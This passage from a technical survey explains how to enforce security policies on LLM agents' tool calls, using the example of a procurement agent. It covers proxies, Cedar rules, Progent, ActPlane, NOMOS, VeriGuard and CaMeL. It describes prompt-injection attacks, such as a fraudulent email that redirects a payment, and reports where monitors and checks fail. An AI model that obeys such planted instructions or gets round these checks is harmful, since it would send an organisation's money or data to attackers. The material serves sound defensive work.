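Rules about tools, arguments or call frequency worked at almost every interception point. Rules about who had delegated authority to the agent hardly worked outside the wrapper, partly because an ordinary web request has no field for a chain of delegation. None of the other three points passed on the expiry date of the caller's credentials.

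The table makes the gateway and the hook look worse than they are. Shaw's tests gave the gateway no destination rules for individual tools and never used the coding agent's own file and web tools. These choices account for 878 of the 1,195 cases that the gateway could not carry and 857 of the hook's 1,188. All of the proxy's 367 missing cases come from the proxy itself, though in some of them it refused an ambiguous address, which is what an owner would want.

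Since Oathpost treats a rule as "not applicable" when the request lacks the necessary field, an owner has to check that each rule can take effect at each point in use. Comparing rulings won't reveal every problem. When Shaw deliberately made the three points drop the arguments from their requests, the ruling stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases, and only comparing the request with the original call exposed the loss. For example, a gateway that drops a payment's currency would pass every comparison of rulings until the finance department wrote a rule about currency.

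Shaw also made 343 working variants of the two rule engines by altering their code. For 66% of these variants, the engines disagreed on at least one case, so Oathpost would have withheld a ruling on such requests. Another 25% passed every test, although some of those changes may have been harmless. Shaw built the system, the tests and the faults, so the results show that the method works on Oathpost but not whether it works on other products.

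### Checking responses as well as requests

A check on the request can't always prevent harm, because nobody knows what a tool will return until it has run. The procurement agent may be allowed to look up a supplier, but the record it gets back may contain bank details or a planted instruction.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) places a proxy between the agent and its tools to check both calls and responses. The proxy runs outside the agent's process and keeps the credentials for the underlying service. It identifies the agent through the platform, not through anything the model writes, and translates each call into an operation on particular records and fields. It can then deny the call, hold it for an outside decision or allow it, possibly with a narrower search. Before the response reaches the model, the proxy filters out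 records, removes fields and masks sensitive text.

Two sets of rules govern each call. The party responsible for the data writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do. The people who run a particular agent can add an agent policy, which can only reduce that maximum. If Π_S is what the owner policy S allows by itself, Π_{S,A} is what remains after adding agent policy A, and T(Π) is the set of exchanges with the service that Π permits, then:

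T(Π_{S,A}) ⊆ T(Π_S)

The proxy guarantees this by taking the stricter of two rulings and the lower of two record limits, keeping only the fields that both policies allow, and applying both policies' search conditions. Suppose the finance department lets agents read supplier names, contracts and payment status, up to 500 records at a time. The procurement team limits its agent to names and payment status for suppliers in its own region, up to 100 records, so the agent gets only this smaller set. If the team later adds bank details to its own policy, the agent still can't read them, because the finance department never allowed that field.

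This arrangement lets many teams configure agents without letting any of them weaken the owner's rules. It doesn't correct mistakes in the owner policy. It also depends on reliable identification, since an agent that could drop its identity would escape its own policy and be able to do anything the owner allows.

The team tested a simplified version on 71 tasks in mock copies of Jira and ServiceNow, two workplace systems for tracking tasks and requests. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and ran 3,621 trials across all configurations. A trial failed if protected data entered the model's context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through.

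With six data-handling rules in the prompt and no proxy, 57.6% of trials failed. Adding the proxy cut this to 0.2%. With each family of related tasks weighted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9), and it was large for all four models. Adding the prompt rules reduced exact disclosures in the agents' answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still entered the context in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules.

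With a second model reviewing the agent's answers, the failure rate on Claude Sonnet was 58.6%, compared with zero with the proxy. The review failed to prevent these cases because it happened only after the data had reached the agent's model and any change had taken effect.

The proxy also reduced agents' task completion rate from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of this drop was intended, since the policy was supposed to deny or hold 12 of the 71 tasks, and agents completed none of those. The completion rate was 90.0% on the five tasks that the policy left alone and 71.7% on the 54 for which it narrowed the request or trimmed the response. The share of trials that were both safe and useful rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. The team chose tasks on which the policy would usually act, so these figures don't predict how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work.

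Removing a value from a response doesn't stop a model from deducing it. Four answers contained a protected email address that the model had never received. The agents had worked it out from a person's name and the organisation's usual address format. In another trial, an agent inferred hidden information from the number of records its searches matched.

Masking has limits too. The proxy could hide anything in a supplier's email that looks like an account number, which would support the procurement agent's third rule, but Millstone and colleagues promise only best-effort masking of patterns in free text. Removing whole fields is reliable if the proxy knows the structure of the response. In a 2026 survey they cite, only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source MCP servers declared the structure of their output.

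### Tools that can do almost anything

The checks described so far work best on narrow tools. A payment function takes a supplier, an invoice and an amount, and a rule can test each one. A shell tool runs a line of text as a command, and a code-execution tool runs whatever program the model writes. One permitted call to either tool can read files, change records, contact other machines or start further programs. The decision point receives the tool's name and the text of the command or program, and has to predict what running it will do.

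The usual response is a list of forbidden commands. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, kept such a list for a coding agent working on a fluid-flow simulator. The list was meant to keep the agent from reading research code in two locations, and it grew from 14 rules to 586 over five weeks. The last revision only extended the bans on 15 already listed commands to a location that earlier versions had overlooked.

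Matching a command's text against a list of forbidden commands fails because many different commands can have the same effect. A command may also run a harmless-looking program that performs the forbidden action. Such a list departs from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

Roy considered 15 routes by which the protected code could reach the model. The text rules alone covered one of them. A sandbox, which limits the files and other resources that a command can reach, covered seven that the text rules missed. Both covered two, and neither covered the remaining five. Roy tried only two of the routes, so most of this classification comes from documentation and reasoning.

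The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that the coding agent's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in file tools follow the agent's permission rules instead, while hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access.

Text rules also block legitimate work. In seven weeks of research, the harness blocked 64 of the agent's commands. Of these, 54 combined several steps, only one of which broke a rule, and the harness blocked the harmless steps too.

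Limiting what a command can do is more reliable than checking its text. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) compared the two approaches using 38 rules taken from real software projects, such as a rule to run the tests before saving a change. It used 114 prepared sequences of actions in which the agent broke a rule, a third of them through a direct tool call, a third through a script, and a third through a file that looked unrelated.

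Three systems that examine tool calls, including a pattern matcher, detected between 34% and 40% of the violations, and almost none of those hidden in other files. ActPlane, which runs in the kernel and follows an action through all the programs it starts, detected 77.2%. Most of its misses came from rules that another model had translated too narrowly, and after one round of corrections it detected 94.7%. The checking slowed a typical agent's work by 1.9%, and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%.

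The message an agent receives with a refusal also affects whether it complies. With only the operating system's generic error message, the agent went on to comply after 31.4% of detections. When ActPlane's message stated which rule applied and what to do instead, it complied after 97.7%. The agent can still ignore that message, so the block must work without its cooperation.

Kernel checks also miss some harm. On 361 workplace tasks designed to tempt an agent into harm, ActPlane reduced unsafe outcomes from 106 to 28. Some of the remaining harm was in the wording of messages or the contents of files, which ActPlane doesn't judge. In other cases, the change happened inside a separate service, and only that service could have refused it. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

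Limiting effects doesn't work in every case either, because the same effect can be legitimate for one program and forbidden for another. In Roy's project, the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, had to read the protected code, but the agent that started the compiler was not allowed to. None of the available mechanisms could identify which program was reading the code. Roy's best approximation is to keep the code under a separate account, let the agent request a build, and return a filtered result. But the agent then loses some of the error messages it needs to fix its mistakes.

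The payment function that fetches bank details from the supplier register follows the same pattern. It uses information that the agent never handles and accepts only a narrow request. A coding agent needs a shell, but the procurement agent can read emails, look up contracts and pay invoices with three or four functions of this kind. Its owner can remove the shell, so the decision point no longer has to predict what a command will do.

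## How the rules are written, combined and verified

Because the procurement agent has only a few narrow tools, its owner can write exact rules about what each one may do. So far the three rules have been English sentences, but a decision point needs them in a form that code can evaluate. Writing them that way forces the author to settle questions that the English leaves open.

### The three rules in Cedar

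Here are the rules in Cedar, the AWS language that AgentCore Policy uses. In this version, the payment function accepts an account number, and the enforcement point labels each request with the number's source.

```
// Limit: pay registered suppliers up to $5,000
permit (
    principal == Agent::"procurement",
    action == Action::"payInvoice",
    resource is Supplier
)
when { resource.registered && context.amountCents <= 500000 };

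// Approval: pay any amount once a person has approved it
permit (
    principal == Agent::"procurement",
    action == Action::"payInvoice",
    resource is Supplier
)
when { resource.registered && context.approved };

// Email ban: never use an account number from an email
forbid (
    principal == Agent::"procurement",
    action in [Action::"payInvoice", Action::"updateBankDetails"],
    resource
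)
when { context.accountSource == "email" };
```

Each rule starts with its effect, `permit` or `forbid`. The lines in brackets are the scope, which Cedar requires in every rule. The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is the tool, and the resource is what the tool acts on, here a supplier. The `when` clause adds conditions. The decision point looks up `resource.registered` in the company's records, while everything under `context` arrives with the request. Amounts are in cents because Cedar compares whole numbers with `<=` and needs a separate function for decimals.

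The approval rule relies on the enforcement point because Cedar can only allow or deny. The agent's first request to make a large payment therefore fails. Once a manager approves, the enforcement point sends the request again with `approved` set to true. It must take that value from a record of approval for this invoice and this amount, never from the model. The email ban covers two actions because the agent in the original fraud changed the supplier's record and then used it to make the payment.

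Cedar evaluates every rule and then combines the results. If any forbid rule is true, it denies the request. If no forbid rule is true and at least one permit rule is, it allows the request. If no rule is true, it denies the request. Three payments to the registered paper supplier show each outcome:

| Request | Limit | Approval | Email ban | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,800, account from the supplier register, no approval | True | False | False | Allow |
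| $12,000, account from the supplier register, no approval | False | False | False | Deny |
| $4,800, account from an email, no approval | True | False | True | Deny |

No rule permits or forbids an unapproved payment of $12,000, so Cedar denies it by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

The $4,800 payment to the emailed account satisfies the limit rule, but the email ban overrides it, even if a manager approves the payment. Cedar's documentation explains that forbid rules take priority so that a reader can rely on them without checking any existing or future permit rule. If another team wrote a broad rule letting every company agent pay registered suppliers up to $10,000, it would accidentally double the procurement agent's limit, because that limit is only a permit rule. The email ban would still hold. An owner who wants a ceiling that no other team can raise should write it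 as a forbid rule.

AWS has used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's engine has both of these properties and that the order of the rules never affects the decision. In a system that stops at the first matching rule, such as Agentao, moving a rule can change the decision.

Cedar handles errors less cautiously. If a rule refers to a field that the request lacks, evaluation produces an error and Cedar skips the rule. Skipping a permit rule is safe because it can only remove a permission, but skipping a forbid rule can allow a request that should be blocked. If a gateway fails to pass on `accountSource`, for example, Cedar skips the email ban and the limit rule lets $4,800 go to the fraudster. The designers chose this behaviour so that adding one faulty rule to a hundred working ones would not block every request. Cedar's response lists any errors, so an enforcement point can refuse the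 call whenever the list isn't empty. Checking rules in advance against a declared list of fields also prevents most evaluation errors, provided requests arrive in the declared form.

A safer email ban replaces the last line with this:

```
unless { context has accountSource &&
         context.accountSource == "register" };
```

Cedar now denies the payment if the label is missing or the number came from a PDF or a web page. The agent can't change a supplier's bank details at all, because a new number never comes from the register. As AWS points out, an `unless` clause on a forbid rule only exempts a request from the ban, so the payment still needs a permit rule.

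Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent, leaves more to the author. A Rego rule can compute any structured value from the request and the company's data, so it can return "review" together with the name of the manager who should approve. But the author has to build the safe defaults by writing a line such as `default allow := false` and defining `allow` so that it fails whenever a prohibition applies. Rego suits a company that needs elaborate answers, but Cedar's fixed scheme is better for three rules about payments because the author can't combine them incorrectly.

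### Privileges for a single task

Standing rules have to permit everything the agent might need, so the rules above would let an agent make payments even when its task is only to summarise contracts. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a narrower policy for each task. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, and specifies what happens when a call is blocked: the run ends, the user decides, or the agent gets an error message. Progent checks forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

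Nobody could write such a policy by hand for every request, so a language model drafts it from the user's task before the agent reads anything untrusted. The model then proposes changes as the agent learns more. If the user asks the agent to pay the paper supplier's latest invoice, the policy might first allow only a search for that invoice, and later allow a payment of $4,800 to supplier 2207.

A planted instruction could fool the model that updates the policy, so ordinary code checks each change. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

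A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. Progent tests this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a tool call that P′ allows and P does not. If none exists, the change takes effect at once. If one exists, the change needs approval. A fooled model can therefore propose permission to change bank details, but it can't add that permission unnoticed.

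In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, another collection of injection attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so these figures don't measure the protection the solver provides. Most of the benefit came from the first draft of the policy, which reduced the success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any updates. When a person reviewed the first draft and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had little to do.

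*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the concern that hostile text in a tool's result may lead Progent to relax its own rules. The solver detects the relaxation, but this helps only if whoever reviews it rejects it.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports less favourable results for Progent's automatic version. It was tested on AgentDojo's banking tasks with Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter open-weight model, acting as the agent and writing the policies. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the sixteen attacks that still succeeded involved two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. A policy drafted from such a request can't restrict the payment to the right account number, so it allows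 the attacker's.

The procurement agent's owner would have the same problem, because "pay the paper supplier" doesn't contain an account number either. The remedy is a standing rule about where account numbers may come from. Progent supports standing rules that no task policy can weaken, though its AgentDojo tests used them only to allow harmless read-only tools.

### Rules triggered by events and combinations

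*AgentSpec* approaches the problem from the opposite direction, with rules that describe when to intervene. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a check and an enforcement. A rule for large invoices could look like this:

```
rule @inspect_large_payment
trigger PayInvoice
check amount_over_5000
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is an event, such as an attempted action, a change in the environment or the end of a task. The check calls a small function that returns true or false and can examine everything the agent has done. The enforcement can stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action or ask the model to reconsider. These options make AgentSpec useful for robots and cars, where refusing to act may be dangerous. For example, one rule increases a car's following distance when another vehicle comes within ten metres.

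AgentSpec allows an action when no rule fires, so it lets through any case the rule writer forgot, while Cedar and Progent would refuse it. Asking the model to reconsider isn't hard enforcement either, because a manipulated model may reach the same decision again.

In the 2025 tests, hand-written rules caught more than 90% of unsafe program runs by a coding agent and stopped every hazardous task by a simulated household robot. The robot's success on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that were in the tests, so the results show that the language can express such rules, but not that an author will think of them in advance. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model, which give some idea of the difference, caught 87% of the risky code but only 71% of the robot's hazards, and prevented violations in five of eight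 driving scenarios.

Some dangers appear only in combinations of actions. Reading the supplier register is harmless, and so is sending an email, but an agent that does one after the other may be sending bank details to a stranger. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, write rules for such cases in answer set programming, a form of logic programming. The author states facts and rules, and a solver works out what follows. A rule for the procurement agent might be:

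```
deny(Run) :- read_bank_details(Run), sends_outside(Run).
```

A rule can deny any run that both reads bank details and sends something outside the company. The rule doesn't name any tools, so it also covers an email tool that the company installs later, as long as someone records that the tool sends data outside. ToolGuardian gathers such facts from a tool's system calls, trial runs and source code as well as its description, because a malicious tool can have an innocent description.

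Ravindran and Deochake tested the system on 16 tools, eight of them malicious, and on 20 scenarios of tools in use. The logic rules were right 88% of the time about which tools to admit. Adding evidence from source code exposed more risks but also blocked more harmless tools. In the 20 scenarios, the logic rules, a conventional program with risk scores, and a language model given the same facts and policy all made no mistakes. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers removed the rules about combinations. On this small test, having the right rules and facts mattered more than the language used to express them. Logic rules do have the advantage that a person can read them and see why the system refused a call.

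### Rules that depend on history

The simplest rule about past actions is a spending total. Suppose the owner also wants the agent to spend no more than $20,000 a day. A Cedar rule can't add up earlier payments, because its result depends only on the request and the attributes that come with it, as AWS explains. Something outside the rule must keep the total and supply it:

```
context.paidTodayCents + context.amountCents <= 2000000
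```

The difficult part is maintaining the total. If the counter increases only when the bank confirms a payment, several payments in progress can together exceed the limit. If it increases when the decision point allows a payment, failed transfers use up the allowance. A sound counter reserves the amount when the decision point allows the payment and releases it if the transfer fails. The rule's author also has to define a day. A total that resets at midnight allows $20,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $20,000 two minutes later, but a rolling 24-hour window does not.

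The system also needs to track when an approval has been used, or the agent could reuse it. In NOMOS, each confirmation works only once. In one test, a customer confirmed a flight booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the gate blocked the agent when it retried without asking again. This is inconvenient for the customer, but the agent might have changed the booking between attempts. Yu and colleagues also allow only real tool results and the user's own messages into the record used by the rules, so an email claiming that the manager has approved a payment does not count as approval.

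### What a monitor cannot guarantee

Even with a perfect record of the past, a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts it before a forbidden one can't enforce every rule. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, so it can't enforce liveness properties, which say that something good eventually happens.

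Let σ be the full sequence of a program's steps and σ[..i] its first i steps. A policy is a safety property if every violation happens at some definite point and nothing afterwards can undo it:

if σ violates the policy, there is an i such that every sequence beginning with σ[..i] also violates it.

The daily spending limit meets this definition because a specific payment breaks it, the one that takes the total past $20,000, and the monitor can stop the agent just before that payment. The rule "Every valid invoice eventually gets paid" doesn't meet it. The agent could still pay later, however long it has delayed, so the monitor can never be certain that the rule has been broken, and halting the agent would only ensure that the invoice stays unpaid.

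If the rule sets a deadline, such as payment within 30 days, the monitor can detect a violation on day 31, but it can't keep the deadline from passing or make the agent pay. The company needs another mechanism, such as a scheduled job that alerts a person on day 25. Schneider's definition also excludes some secrecy rules, because whether an email reveals a secret can depend on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different. A monitor that watches only one run can't make that comparison.

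These monitors enforce only prohibitions, so a decision point that denies everything satisfies every rule it can enforce. Tests of the rules therefore have to measure completed work as well as blocked attacks.

Some checkers can do more than Schneider's monitor. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) checks response plans that a language model drafts for a security operations centre, the team that handles an organisation's cyber incidents. The checker receives the whole plan before anyone acts on it, so it can find missing steps as well as forbidden ones. If a plan restores a computer without first collecting evidence from it, the checker inserts the missing step, which an analyst still has to carry out. None of the 200 incidents in the main evaluation needed such an insertion, so the researchers demonstrated it on separate examples.

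### Turning a written policy into rules

Most organisations already have policies written for people. Translating them into rules by hand is slow, but a language model can draft the rules in minutes. Yu and colleagues' NOMOS compiler does this for tool calls, and their results show why nobody should enforce such drafts unchecked.

The compiler splits the document into clauses and asks a model five times to turn each clause into rules, using a fixed list of conditions that a person has prepared. Ordinary code then checks for rules that cannot work and keeps the rules that appear in at least three of the five drafts. In τ²-bench, 29 of the 79 draft rules for the airline policy and 7 of the 53 for the shop policy had a structural defect. After repairs, rejections and merging duplicates, ten airline rules and five shop rules remained.

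The shop's policy tells the agent to establish the customer's identity at the start of each conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the customer was identified, so no conversation could have continued. The compiler detected this circular dependency by comparing the tools the rule blocked with the tools that could satisfy its condition, and removed the two identification tools from the rule. Other draft rules required the customer's approval before the agent could check a flight's status, or tested an argument that the tool didn't have. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks in a separate trial, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five shop rules could not function. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

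A rule can pass these checks and still mean the opposite of the policy. One telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The team found the error by applying the rule to recorded conversations from an agent with no gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations the agent had handled correctly.

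On τ²-bench, the finished rules cut the share of the airline agent's data changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. In the shop, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The team measured this with a separate set of hand-written rules, since measuring with the enforced rules would have been circular. The airline agent also made only 116 changes instead of 353, because the gate blocked so many.

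The airline agent still completed more of its tasks. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which could be due to chance, but the rate at which it succeeded on all three attempts rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, which was statistically significant. On this benchmark, a forbidden change usually makes the task fail, and a refusal let the agent correct itself. The shop agent's success rate hardly changed.

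Results on AgentDojo show that the same approach can sharply reduce the number of tasks an agent completes elsewhere. One rule let the agent act only on recipients, links and files that the user had named. In the mock chat workspace, this reduced successful attacks from 70.5% to zero, but it also reduced completed tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. Users there often ask the agent to act on something it finds in a message, and the rule blocks this just as it blocks an attack. The procurement agent also has to act on content in messages, because its invoices arrive by email. Its rules need a trusted source other than the user's own words, and the supplier register is the obvious one.

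### Proving that a rule's code is correct

NOMOS looks for known kinds of defect. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, aim for a mathematical proof. A model writes each policy as a small Python function, together with a formal specification of what the function must do. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the function, and passes it to a program verifier. The verifier tries to prove a statement of the form

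{C_pre} p {C_post}

This means that if the conditions C_pre hold before function p runs, the conditions C_post hold when it finishes. For the email ban, C_post could require the function to return "deny" whenever the account number's source is an email. If the proof fails, the verifier reports why, and the model tries again.

While the agent is running, the function needs values for its arguments, such as the amount and the source of the account number. VeriGuard gets these values from a language model that reads the agent's inputs and outputs. The design is weakest here because the proof covers only the function, not the model. If a fraudulent email says that its bank details match the supplier register, the model may wrongly give the source as "register", and the function, working as proven, will then allow the payment.

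Miculicich and colleagues use a model to extract the values because the agent's data may have no fixed structure, and code would be less flexible. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for an agent that reads free text to answer medical questions, but payments don't require it, because the amount is already a field in the tool call and the enforcement point can record where the account number came from.

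In tests on Agent Security Bench, no attack succeeded against VeriGuard with any of four models. The proof step is unlikely to explain this result, because successful attacks had already reached zero before it was added in a test that introduced the components one at a time. A language model that simply judged each action against the policy also stopped every attack, but agents completed more tasks under VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 63.3%, compared with 40.2% under the model judge.

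### Fixed rules or a model as judge

A model judge could still be the better choice for some rules. The strongest argument for one is that it can read the whole policy, so nobody has to list the conditions for every case in advance. It can also apply a rule such as "don't pressure the customer", which no lookup can test.

The argument against using a model as the judge is that its rulings can change even when the policy hasn't. Barbieri and colleagues rejected a model judge for SOCpilot because a second unpredictable component would make the rulings harder to audit and to compare between runs. Their experiment also shows that models can respond unpredictably to a written policy. They put the same policy text into the prompts of two models that were drafting incident plans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rules much more often with the text than without it, while GPT-5.2 broke them slightly less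 often. The fixed rules removed 466 actions that lacked a required approval, and the plans still covered as many of the steps that human analysts had taken in the same incidents.

Compiled rules are much faster and cheaper to run than a model acting as a judge. Yu and colleagues built a judge, based on an earlier system called PolicyGuard, that reads the whole conversation before each change to data. The airline agent succeeded at its tasks about as often with the judge as with the compiled rules. But the judge needed 347 model calls over 250 simulated conversations and lengthened the average conversation from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds, while the compiled rules took about three microseconds per decision. When the team replaced the judge's model with a smaller one that could run on the company's own machines, the agent had a 16% chance of succeeding in all five attempts, half its chance with the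 compiled rules.

The same researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review 160 of the agents' changes and compared its verdicts with those of their hand-written checking rules. The two agreed about half the time. When both applied the same clauses, they disagreed on 77 changes. In 30 of these, Claude had the facts wrong. For example, it ruled that under a 24-hour rule customers could not cancel bookings made 23 hours earlier. Another 43 disagreements depended on how the policy was interpreted. Three were real violations that the hand-written rules had missed, and the researchers added two rules to cover them. Claude, which was given the full policy, also flagged 14 changes under clauses that nobody had turned into rules.

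These results suggest that fixed rules should decide whether a payment goes through, because they are fast and get dates and amounts right. A model can review the log afterwards and look for violations that no rule covers. Its mistakes then waste some of a person's reading time, but an email that manipulates the model can't release any money.

### Whether the rules say what the organisation meant

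A proof or a structural check tests whether a rule matches a specification. If the person who wrote the specification misunderstood the policy, the rule can match the specification but not the intended policy.

An independent check can contain the same mistake as the rule it tests. Under the airline's policy, customers can't modify basic economy flights but can upgrade the cabin on them. The compiled rule blocked both. The team's hand-written rules for checking it contained the same mistake, so the comparison showed perfect agreement. The researchers found the error only by rereading the policy after the judge questioned some of the refusals.

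Sometimes the document is ambiguous. The airline requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking, but doesn't say whether one "yes" can cover several changes listed together by the agent. The unprotected agent's violation rate is 36.8% if it can and 66.3% if it can't. No verifier can determine which reading is intended, and the difference affects every customer who wants to change two things at once.

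Missing rules are harder to notice than wrong ones. The compiler found rules in only eight of the 12 sections of the shop's policy. More than half of the shop's remaining violations fell under two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules, one about where refunds may go and the other about exchanging an item for itself. NOMOS's rules can only block calls, so the gate lets through anything that no rule blocks.

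A rule can also match the policy and still let an attack through. In AgentDojo's banking tests, the policy allowed payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. The gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in eight of 288 trials the agent responded to the planted instruction by paying someone else who was already in the history. Yu and colleagues also describe an attack their tests could not include, in which a fraudster gets into the history by sending the victim a small payment, and the policy then allows the agent to pay the fraudster.

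The procurement agent's rules have gaps of this kind too. "Registered supplier" might or might not include one that registered this morning. "Up to $5,000" could apply to each payment, each invoice or each supplier per month. The Cedar version applies it to each payment, a choice made without consulting anyone. The finance department can answer these questions if someone presents them as concrete cases, such as whether the agent may pay a $9,000 invoice in two halves, which the Cedar rules above would allow.

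## Explicit control flows and tracking where data came from

Splitting an invoice is one way permitted calls can add up to something the owner would forbid. Suppose the procurement agent may also read any contract and email any registered supplier. A second registered paper company offers a quote and asks for the buyer's current terms so that it can match them. The agent looks up the existing supplier's contract and replies with the prices. The rules allow each call, but together the calls give a competitor confidential information.

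A rule about combinations, like those in ToolGuardian, could catch this pair, but someone would have to anticipate it, and 20 tools make 380 ordered pairs, not counting longer sequences. The alternative is to fix the steps before the agent reads any outside text. If the finance manager asked the agent only to acknowledge new emails, the steps contain no contract lookup, and nothing in an email can add one.

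In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) present six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models, so each design rules out some tasks to make the agent safer. The designs differ in how much they leave to the model.

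### How much the model gets to choose

In the strictest design, a developer writes the steps in code and the model cannot change them: fetch the email, extract the invoice number and amount, find the matching purchase order, compare the amounts, then pay the invoice or refer it to a person. The model does only the extraction. Programmers often write such a workflow as a state machine, which lists the states an invoice can be in and the permitted moves between them. If an invoice must move from "received" to "matched" before it can move to "paid", no wording in an email can make the agent skip the comparison. The drawback is that the workflow handles only what its author foresaw, so a supplier's question about delivery dates has to go to a person.

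In an action selector, the model responds to a request by choosing one of several prepared actions. It never receives the results, so text injected into them can't influence it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer service bot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password. Such a system could let an employee ask whether invoice 8841 has been paid, but it couldn't process a supplier's email.

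In plan-then-execute, the model itself writes the list of calls, using only the user's request, and the harness then allows only the calls on that list. If a user asks for today's schedule to be sent to the boss, the plan is one calendar lookup and one email to the boss's address. Malicious text in a calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes a looser version in which the agent works normally while an isolated planner produces a reference set of actions. The planner sees only the user's instruction and the tool descriptions. A check passes any call by the agent whose tool and arguments exactly match an action in that set.

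Some jobs involve many documents, any of which may be malicious. To collect a month's invoices, for example, an agent can give each file to a separate model that has no tools and can only answer yes or no to whether it is an invoice. An attacker could still get a malicious file counted as an invoice, as they could with a fake invoice, but the file can't affect how the agent treats the others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this map-reduce, after a method of splitting up large computations.

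The user can also be the attacker. If a customer tries to talk a sales bot into a large discount, the system can turn the request into a database query, then delete the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

### One model plans and another reads

With plan-then-execute, something still has to read the emails, and if the planning model reads them, they can influence the arguments it writes for later calls. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between the two models.

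If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2. The privileged model then tells the controller to show the user $VAR2. It handles only the variable names and never reads the email or the summary. Willison allowed an exception when the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, since the controller can confirm that the answer is one of them before passing it to the privileged model.

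Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model defeats the protection.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. If an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the wrong address, without having read any of the attacker's text.

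### The fraudulent bank details in CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced the DeepMind team's CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to defend against prompt injection. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs the program while tracking where every value came from.

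Suppose the finance manager asks the procurement agent to pay the invoice in the paper supplier's latest email, and the payment function accepts an account number, as in the Cedar example. The privileged model might write this:

```
email = get_latest_email(supplier=2207)
invoice = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the invoice number, amount and account in [email]",
    output_schema=Invoice)
pay_invoice(supplier=2207, number=invoice.number,
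            amount=invoice.amount, account=invoice.account)
```

The latest email is the fraudulent one. The sender asks us to change the supplier's bank record and send $4,800 to a new account.

The request to change the record fails immediately because the program contains no call that changes records, the model that wrote the program never reads the email, and the model that reads the email has no tools.

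The account number gets further because the quarantined model finds the fraudster's number in the email and returns it, as the program instructs. The fraud therefore doesn't depend on fooling this model. But the interpreter has labelled the email as coming from an outside sender, and it gives the same label to every value derived from the email. CaMeL's labels, called capabilities, record a value's sources and who may read it. Before `pay_invoice` runs, the interpreter calls a policy, a short function that the owner has written for this tool. The policy checks the label on the account number and, because the number didn't come from the supplier register, refuses the payment or asks the manager.

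The fixed program protects the bank record, while the label lets the policy block the payment to the fraudster. Without that policy, CaMeL would have made the payment while still following its plan.

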